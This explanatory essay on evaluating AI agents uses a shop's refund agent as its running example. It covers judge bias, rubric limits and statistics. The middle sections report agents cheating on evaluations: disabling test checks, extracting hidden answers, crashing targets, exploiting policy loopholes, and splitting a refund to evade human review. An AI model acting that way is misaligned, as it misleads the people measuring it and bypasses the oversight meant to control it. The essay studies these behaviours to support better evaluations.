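In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's answers. They began with criteria that code can check, such as whether a program passes a test, so they knew the right verdicts. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed item as passed in its own work as in the work of unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so such mistakes were rare, but they heavily favoured its own work. Most other judges showed a much weaker bias on these problems, and a few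 showed none.

Part of the effect could be that strong models make subtler mistakes. When the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed above 7 in three of four groups. It could also be that a model that misunderstands a problem when answering it misunderstands it again when judging. The score is inflated whether or not the model favours answers because they are its own.

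On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model gave its own nearly 11. The Llama models did not strongly favour their own answers. With no answer key, these figures compare each judge with the majority verdict of five judges. Penalties were especially prone to this bias, because judges tended to overlook faults in their own answers.

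The obvious remedies help less than one would hope:

- Hiding which model wrote the answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers. A judge can prefer its own style without knowing whose it is.
- Objective criteria don't remove the bias, as the programming problems show.
- A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias in Pombal and colleagues' tests but didn't eliminate it.

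Self-preference matters for ShellBench because GPT-6.1 Sol was both a contestant and the judge. It came third with 61.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, with 62.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. Koc and colleagues didn't measure self-preference, and Sol may have none. But if Sol's score included a bonus as large as GPT-5's on HealthBench, its score without the bonus would be about 57%, which would put it behind Gemini 4 Carbon in fourth place. The shop should choose a judge from a different family than any of the agents it is comparing.

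### What the judge sees, and how much of it

Some errors come from showing the judge too little. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model checked each step, it caught every fault of these four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

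The shop's judge therefore needs the whole trace if the rubric covers anything beyond the closing message, but judges can be unreliable on long traces. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy fell sharply once the material exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance. The judges also often excused a safety violation at the end of a long run of good behaviour, so they would probably miss the violation if an agent was helpful for twenty messages and then refunded an unverified customer.

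In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of people working on computers. The median recording had 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so each showed competent work on the wrong request. In one example, the instructions asked for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it perfectly.

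On the harder half of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on good recordings and on bad ones. It rejected 90% of the bad recordings but also 28% of the good ones. A smaller Qwen model without tools was too lenient, accepting 95% of the good recordings but also 56% of the bad ones. Tools helped GPT-5.5 find the relevant evidence but made some other models worse. The researchers had selected the harder items because three other models often misjudged them, and on the easier items GPT-5.5 reached 92.6%. They didn't test any model from the GPT-6 generation, which may do better.

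### When the experts disagree

It may be unfair to expect a judge to match human experts who don't fully agree with one another. The two people who marked exam answers for *BLUEX v2* agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, so roughly 0.82 is a practical ceiling on how closely a judge could agree with both of them.

The ceiling explains only part of the gap. The *BLUEX v2* judge reached 0.69 with one marker and 0.64 with the other, and most of its errors were too lenient. The *ClawTrack* judge came much closer, with a kappa of 0.85 against people, compared with 0.87 between the people themselves, though on a sample of only 50 steps. Agreement also depends on what the grader has to decide. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), kappa between a judge and the majority of four experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four aspects of the same 100 runs. Using the majority of several experts is a sensible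 precaution because it reduces the effect of each expert's quirks.

The usual argument for narrower criteria is that raters can agree on them more closely. Two supervisors may argue about whether a message was "helpful", but will rarely disagree about whether it said when the money would arrive. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split customer-service and similar tasks into small subgoals. The judge's agreement with a human rater, measured by kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.92 on 42 subgoals from one benchmark and 31 from another. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a separate judge for each item agreed with experts more often than one judge giving an overall verdict.

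Other evidence is less clear. For *iOSWorld* (2026), four people graded agents that operate a phone. Kappa between the judge and each person ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on whole tasks, and from 0.67 to 0.72 on single criteria. Agreement varied less on single criteria, but the highest figures were for whole tasks. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time, possibly because a narrow question makes a fault easier to excuse. Narrow criteria probably help, but the shop should test them on its own conversations before relying on them.

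### What narrow criteria leave out

Narrow criteria can lead graders to agree about the wrong thing. One ShellBench task asks for a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at, and for the names of the files that determined the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they didn't name the right files. Those 331 received the same verdict as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. The judge may have applied every criterion correctly, but the 29% pass rate would confuse a user who cared only about the choice of restaurant.

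The label on a criterion can mislead too. The most frequently failed safety criterion among ShellBench's public tasks requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, and 80% of attempts failed it. An answer can fail just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues think the same is true of six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that set, so their safety figures partly measure whether the answer was complete.

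A rubric also misses whatever its writers didn't think of. An agent could pass all five items for the kettle message and still tell the customer that she should have read the manual. A sixth item about blaming the customer would catch that, but not other faults that nobody anticipated. For open-ended professional work, *Work Agents* still treats expert judgement as the reference. It describes a benchmark, Remote Labor Index, in which trained evaluators and subject experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept the whole piece of work.

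The shop could do something similar on a small scale. Each month, a supervisor could read fifty complete conversations without the rubric, mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, and only then look at the judge's scores. If she rejects conversations that scored well, she can check whether the judge misapplied an item or the rubric lacked an item for the problem.

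## Can an agent pass without doing the task?

Most of the false passes described so far were accidents, in which an agent did the wrong thing and a faulty grader passed it. Capable agents also find and exploit such faults. Suppose the shop's refund tool has a test mode that records a refund without sending any money. If the agent uses this mode on the kettle task, the database will show one $80 refund on order 1042, as the grader requires, but the customer will receive no money.

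In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, proposed a definition of such behaviour. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then the name of the NIST centre behind AI 800-2. On their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so that its solution undermines the measurement. They distinguish two types:

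- In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information during the trial that improperly gives away the answer. For example, it might find the shop's table of expected final orders and copy from it.
- In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the check without achieving its purpose, as with the refund tool's test mode.

Solution contamination happens during the trial, unlike contamination of the training data, so it can affect a task that no model has seen before.

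The definition doesn't depend on what the model intended. The agent may have used the test mode to fool the grader, or it may have misread the tool's description and believed the customer would get her money. The shop's score is wrong by the same amount either way. CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if no written rule forbade it. The model's intent still matters to a shop deciding whether to trust the agent, but the shop needs other evidence to establish it.

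Leaving out intent makes it less clear which cases the definition covers. The agent that passed τ-bench's impossible requests with empty replies also benefited from a gap between the test's purpose and its grader. It seems odd to say that an agent that does nothing is exploiting anything, but the evaluator has to correct the score either way.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched for cheating in the traces of tests it had run for other purposes. Three language models reviewed each trace, using a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution, and rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI counted findings with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a pass.

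Hamin and Edelman give these results:

| Benchmark | What some models did | Type | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks used) | Looked up a later version of the software, which already contained the fix | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
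| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version, 15 tasks) | Crashed the target server without using the security flaw that the task was about | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. CAISI ran each model once on each SWE-bench Verified task, and all five cases of grader gaming it detected came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Gaming therefore raised that model's score by at least 1 percentage point, while CAISI detected no gain for the others. A difference of that size could change the order of two closely matched models. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks should remove much of the problem.

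The shares are lower bounds because nobody read every trace, and human review could remove the tool's false alarms but not add cases it had missed. A real case of cheating would also go uncounted if the reviewers' average confidence was 4, or if none of them recognised the trick.

The percentages are also shares of all runs, so cheating makes up a larger share of passes. If an agent passes half of its runs, and 1% of all its runs are passes obtained by cheating, then 2% of its passes are false. The percentages cover only the models CAISI had tested, the newest of which was GPT-5, under CAISI's own settings. For example, CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without.

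Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the Cybench analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. Some models also edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores them before grading.

### Loopholes that exist and loopholes that models use

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on most of eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The team's later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered ten benchmarks and reported near-perfect scores on nine.

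These results show that someone who sets out to break a benchmark can usually do it. Published scores aren't necessarily inflated, though, because an agent in an ordinary trial may never notice the loophole or may not use it. The Berkeley team broke SWE-bench Verified, for example, yet CAISI found that cheating had produced a pass in only about 0.3% of its logs for that benchmark.

Low rates of exploitation in old logs don't guarantee low rates in newer models, so known loopholes are still worth closing. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the Berkeley team's repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

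Evaluators can also count attempts to cheat, including failed ones. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI defines cheating as actions that are outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, which is closer to the ordinary idea of breaking rules than CAISI's definition is. Like CAISI, AISI uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

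AISI's staff also review traces by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results they publish. A score can therefore be accurate even if agents often try to cheat, as long as the evaluator catches the attempts that succeed. AISI warns that its monitor may miss some.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. CAISI cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more, but that study used deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, so the study may be better evidence of how models behave when stuck than of how often they cheat on ordinary tasks.

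### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator scores cheating has little effect on the result when cheating is rare, but it had a large effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

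An evaluator can count such trials as failures, discard them or count them as successes. Suppose the shop runs 100 refund trials. The agent issues a proper refund in 60, uses the test mode in 20, and fails without using it in the other 20.

| How cheating counts | Shop's pass rate | METR's estimate for Sol | What the rule assumes about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 60 of 100 = 60% | About 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) | The agent couldn't have done the task honestly |
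| Discarded | 60 of 80 = 75% | About 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) | The agent would have done as well on these trials as on comparable trials where it didn't cheat |
| As success | 80 of 100 = 80% | Over 270 hours | Cheating demonstrates the relevant skill, or the agent could have done the task anyway |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This can underestimate what a model can do, since an agent that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. But it is the right rule for a shop that wants to know how often customers get their money. Any cheating that the evaluator misses still counts as a success.

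Discarding the trials raises the score if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, because most of those trials would otherwise have been failures. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a long time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend here, because extracting a hidden answer takes some skill, but not the skill of writing the program the task asked for. The result of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also far outside the range of the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

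How Sol compares with other models depends on which rule is used. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would have looked like an enormous leap. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

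The shop would do better to remove the test mode and run the trials again than to apply any of the three rules. Rerunning takes little time and compute for refunds, but much more for tasks that take an agent hours.

### When the loophole helps the customer

Some unforeseen solutions are arguably better than the expected one. The best-known example is the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench. The airline's policy said that agents couldn't modify basic economy bookings, and the grader expected them to refuse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 found two ways around this:

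- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification.
- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for that cabin. In some cases it could then downgrade the customer again.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade an insightful and legitimate solution that the benchmark marked as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. There is a good case for this view, since every step was within the written policy, the customer got the flight he needed, and he would have paid extra for the better cabin. A human employee who suggested it might well earn praise.

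But the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests, describes the same behaviour as a way to reach an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. If the test was meant to show whether an agent respects the purpose of a restriction, Opus 4.5 failed. The objection is stronger when the agent downgrades the customer afterwards, because he ends up with a modified basic economy booking, which the airline had ruled out. Even the announcement says that in other contexts such a solution could count as reward hacking, which means gaming an objective in unintended ways.

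Unlike in the other cases, the loophole here lowered the agent's score. If the solution was legitimate, the grader produced a false fail; otherwise the grader was right, though perhaps only because the expected answer was a refusal. The two sides disagree about what the task was supposed to measure, and the policy's wording doesn't settle that.

Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% on Anthropic's corrected version of the airline tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. This turned a near tie into a lead of about 10 points for Opus 4.5. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes may account for only part of the change. Anthropic benefits from the higher score, but Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since adopted many corrections to the benchmark, including several from Anthropic. Anthropic advises against using the original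 airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

### Writing the rule down

Clearer instructions can settle many of these disputes in advance. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the earlier results depended heavily on the policy's wording, and that the model would respect the restriction once its purpose was clear.

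The shop's $100 limit has a similar gap. Given the $150 request, an agent might issue one refund of $100 and another of $50. The customer would be satisfied and each refund would be within the limit, but no human would have looked at the case. The shop could close the gap by writing, "If the total refund on an order would exceed $100, pass the case to a human. Do not split it."

Rules can also be too strict. The CAISI paper *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict in one way and too loose in another. They limited agents to the information and files provided, which might have kept an obedient agent from downloading the target's source code. CAISI thought downloading it was reasonable, since human researchers often do this. The instructions also didn't require agents to use the particular security flaw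 named in the task, so an agent could crash the server some other way and pass without breaking a stated rule.

Under the new instructions, agents may inspect the source code but not look up further details of the flaw, and an attempt fails if it achieves the effect without using that flaw. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms from CAISI's review tool.

A written rule only makes the comparison fair if the evaluator enforces it. Otherwise, an agent that ignores the rule can outscore one that follows it. CAISI suggests discarding the offending trials by hand if violations are rare, and adding a model judge to mark them as failures if violations are common. Rules don't reliably prevent cheating. AISI's models sometimes did things the instructions explicitly prohibited. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so evaluators who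 compare cheating rates should give every model the same instructions.

No set of rules will cover every solution an agent might find. When an agent finds one that the rules don't cover, the shop should ask someone who doesn't know which agent produced it whether it would be acceptable from a member of staff. The shop can then add that decision to the policy and retest every agent under the new wording.

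## What does the score of a whole suite show?

Suppose the shop now has 100 tasks that it trusts, and its agent passes 60 of them. The agent may pass those 60 every time and always fail the other 40, or it may have a 60% chance of passing each task. The shop would have to supervise these two agents differently, but it can't tell them apart from a single run of the suite.

### At least once, or every time

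To tell them apart, the shop has to repeat each task. Evaluators summarise repeated trials with two measures:

- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k trials succeed.

With one trial, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more trials, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that need to be consistent. A programmer can ask for ten bug fixes and keep one that passes the tests, but the shop can't issue ten refunds and then choose one, so pass^k suits it better. If pass^20 on the kettle task is 90%, there is a 90% chance that the next twenty customers with that complaint will all get the right refund.

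An evaluator who runs n trials of a task and sees c successes can estimate both measures by counting groups of k trials. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose the agent passes the kettle task in 7 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. One of these groups contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Another 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the observed pass rate gives 34%. This method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

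The evaluator has to do this for each task and then average the results, because the suite's average success rate doesn't determine either measure. Here are two suites of two tasks each:

| Success rates on the two tasks | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% and 50% | 75% | 94% | 56% |

The averages are equal, but the first agent is more likely to succeed at least once and the second is more likely to succeed every time.

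For the same reason, nobody can work out the average from a published pass^k figure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

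### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

Real agents tend to fall between the two extremes. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the pattern matters because an agent's owner can do something about failures that always fall on the same tasks. If the shop's agent always mishandles requests over $100, for example, the shop can send all of those requests to its staff. No such rule would help if the agent failed one request in ten at random.

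The comment draws on work by the same researchers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They used GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

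- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

The researchers measure consistency of results by taking the share of successful trials on each task, p, and calculating (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five trials of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because they wanted metrics that don't depend on how capable the agent is.

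Their main finding is that two years of new models improved overall reliability only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Users may still be better off, because an agent's consistency score can fall as it solves tasks more often. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score for consistency of results drops from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^5 rises from 0 to 33%. The shop should therefore use pass^k to judge how well customers will fare, and the consistency score to judge whether the remaining failures follow a pattern.

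Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same instructions were worded differently. This matters for refunds because customers describe the same problem in different ways. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model, though recent models broke the rules less often overall. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

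The study is small for such a broad conclusion. It used one scaffold per benchmark, and a model judge decided what counted as a violation. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero wherever they could. This reduces the randomness in word choice and may make the models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. The study also ran only five trials per task. An agent with an even chance of passing each task should score 0 for consistency of results, but with five trials it will score 0.2 on average.

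### How far off could 60% be?

The shop also needs to know how much its 60% would change with a different set of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate in that population. For n pass-or-fail tasks with one trial each and a success rate of p, it is:

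standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The shop would need 400 tasks to halve the standard error.

Repeating the same tasks helps less, because the error has two sources. One is variation between trials, since an agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. The other is variation between tasks, since the shop might have happened to write easy ones. More trials reduce only the first. How much they help depends on how the 60% came about:

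| How the agent reaches 60% on 100 tasks | Standard error, 1 trial per task | 5 trials per task | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% chance on every task | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 0 |
| 40 tasks always solved, 20 never, 40 half the time | 4.9 points | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 60 tasks always solved, 40 never | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |

The middle row is the most realistic. In it, five trials per task reduce the error by only a fifth, and unlimited trials by only a quarter. If the shop instead ran 500 different tasks once each, the error would be 2.2 points, but writing 400 more sound tasks would take much more work than rerunning the old ones. People often run 100 tasks five times each and mistakenly put n = 500 into the formula. This also gives 2.2 points, which is correct only for the first row.

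Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to make scores vary less between runs. Doing so changes the behaviour that the test is meant to measure, and it can turn variation between trials into variation between tasks, which running more trials cannot remove.

The table is about the agent's accuracy on refund requests in general, which NIST's AI 800-3 calls generalized accuracy. The shop may instead want to know only how the agent does on these 100 tasks, which is benchmark accuracy. Variation between tasks then doesn't matter, and in the third row one run gives the exact answer.

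NIST tested the distinction on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, says that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of those pairs, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but NIST couldn't conclude that it would do better on similar ones. The simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals are wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

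NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It gives narrower intervals but makes more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between trials on the same question from variation in difficulty between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent across trials in the table set, but the questions in that set varied more in difficulty. The shop could use this method to learn whether its agent performs inconsistently on the same task or fails consistently on a few tasks. However, NIST's data come from questions and answers, and agents' results may fit the assumptions less well.

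All of these methods assume that the tasks are a random sample. The shop's staff picked them, so the true uncertainty is larger than 5 points, by an amount no formula can calculate.

### Five versions of the same kettle

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the shop writes 20 different situations and makes five versions of each, with a kettle, a toaster, a lamp, a fan and a radio. If the agent can handle a situation with the kettle, it can probably handle it with the toaster. In the extreme case, where the agent always passes or fails all five versions together, the shop learns only as much as it would from 20 tasks, and the standard error is 11 points instead of 5.

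Statisticians correct for this with *clustered* standard errors, which account for how strongly results within each group are correlated. Miller calculated them for real models on several tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%, so the size of the problem is hard to guess without calculating it.

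Agent suites often contain such groups, such as several bugs from one software project or several requests to one simulated airline. Evaluators don't always correct for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the shop, its 5 points should be between 8 and 12.

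### Comparing agents task by task

Suppose the shop tries a second agent on the same 100 tasks and it passes 68. Treated as two separate scores, the 8-point lead has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points in the first agent's favour to 21 in the second's. But the shop knows how both agents did on each task:

| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
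|---|---|---|
| First agent passes | 59 | 1 |
| First agent fails | 9 | 31 |

The agents got the same result on 90 tasks, and the second agent won 9 of the other 10. A *paired* comparison uses the difference on each task, so tasks that are hard for both agents no longer add noise. The standard error falls to 3.1 points and the interval runs from 2 to 14, which is fairly good evidence that the second agent is better. If the agents had disagreed on 40 tasks and the second had won 24 of them, the lead would still be 8 points, but the standard error would be 6.3 points and the lead could easily be luck.

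A paired comparison requires both agents to have attempted the same tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the lead, which would disappear on the 113 shared tasks only if Astra had scored about 69 points above its overall average on the other nine. Reporting both models' scores on the 113 shared tasks would have shown whether it did.

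Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models. In its test with six models and 1,497 questions, claims about which model beat which held up only if the analysis both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

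### Whose requests are in the suite?

A precise score can still answer the wrong question if the suite contains the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose the shop divides its suite equally among three kinds of request, but its real customers mostly want ordinary refunds:

| Kind of request | Quick agent | Careful agent | Share of suite | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 98% | 90% | One third | 90% |
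| Refund over $100 | 60% | 90% | One third | 7% |
| Customer who fails the identity check | 50% | 90% | One third | 3% |
| *Overall, weighted like the suite* | *69%* | *90%* | | |
| *Overall, weighted like real requests* | *94%* | *90%* | | |

The careful agent scores much higher on the suite, but the quick agent would handle more real requests correctly. The shop may still prefer the careful one, because the quick agent mishandles half of the customers who fail the identity check, and more fraudsters would come once they heard about it. No single set of weights reflects both concerns, so the shop should report each kind of request separately and use the total only as a convenient summary.

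Weights can change who leads a public benchmark too. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long work tasks in 11 fields. According to *Tamindir's En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. When SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where it says safety filters held both models back, Astra comes first. A company that wants an agent for biology should keep the biology tasks in, because its staff will run into the same filters. A researcher who wants to know what the models can do without the filters has a reason to leave the affected tasks out.

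SemiAnalysis also left out government, property and insurance, because it expects the first large revenues from AI to come from other sectors. That is sensible for a firm that advises investors, but it makes the total weak evidence about office work in general. Readers can discover such gaps only by reading the list of tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to state which aspects of a capability they have excluded. It also warns that automatic grading can lead them to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

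A suite's score also depends on the balance between cases where the agent should act and cases where it should hold back. If a refund is the right outcome in 90 of 100 tasks, an agent that always gives one scores 90%. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

### Hard tasks to improve on, easy tasks to protect

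Anthropic distinguishes two purposes for a suite. A *capability suite* contains tasks that the agent often fails, so that developers can see it improve. A *regression suite* contains tasks that the agent already handles, so that developers notice if a change breaks something. A score of 60% is useful in a capability suite because it leaves room to measure improvement, but in a regression suite it is alarming because the agent is failing tasks it used to handle. As the agent improves, developers can move tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite.

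An agent that passes all 40 unrelated tasks in a regression suite could still fail up to 7% of similar requests, even though the standard error formula gives zero when every task passes. After 200 passes out of 200, the limit is about 1.5%. People also often mistake a chance failure for a regression. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each task will fail at least one of 50 in about 40% of runs, even with no changes. The shop should therefore rerun a failed task several times before it blames the latest update.

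Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. This is a good way to check whether a fix worked. But the shop would have picked those tasks because an agent got them wrong, so the score will probably be lower than the agent's success rate with ordinary customers.

### When the label says more than the tasks

The public usually sees benchmark scores under a short label such as "coding ability", which can be broader than the tasks in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug reports and requests from popular Python projects. It includes no other programming languages, and no tasks that involve designing a new product or finding out what a client wants. A score of 80% shows that an agent resolved 80% of these issues, but it means the agent can do 80% of coding only if the other work is equally hard for agents.

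A narrow suite can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave models one attempt at short problems, but the model's gains were on longer ones.

The name of METR's time horizons is even easier to misread. A time horizon of 12 hours describes how long the tasks take a skilled person who is new to the project. METR says on its own page that it doesn't mean an agent can work alone for 12 hours, or do anything an employee does in a day and a half. Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Transformer quotes METR's list of further differences from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and few tasks with scarce resources.

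Newer tests suggest that these differences matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch is one employer with unusual work, so others might judge the models differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes this kind of gap to a selection effect, in which tests that a computer can mark as right or wrong favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

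### Running out of hard tasks

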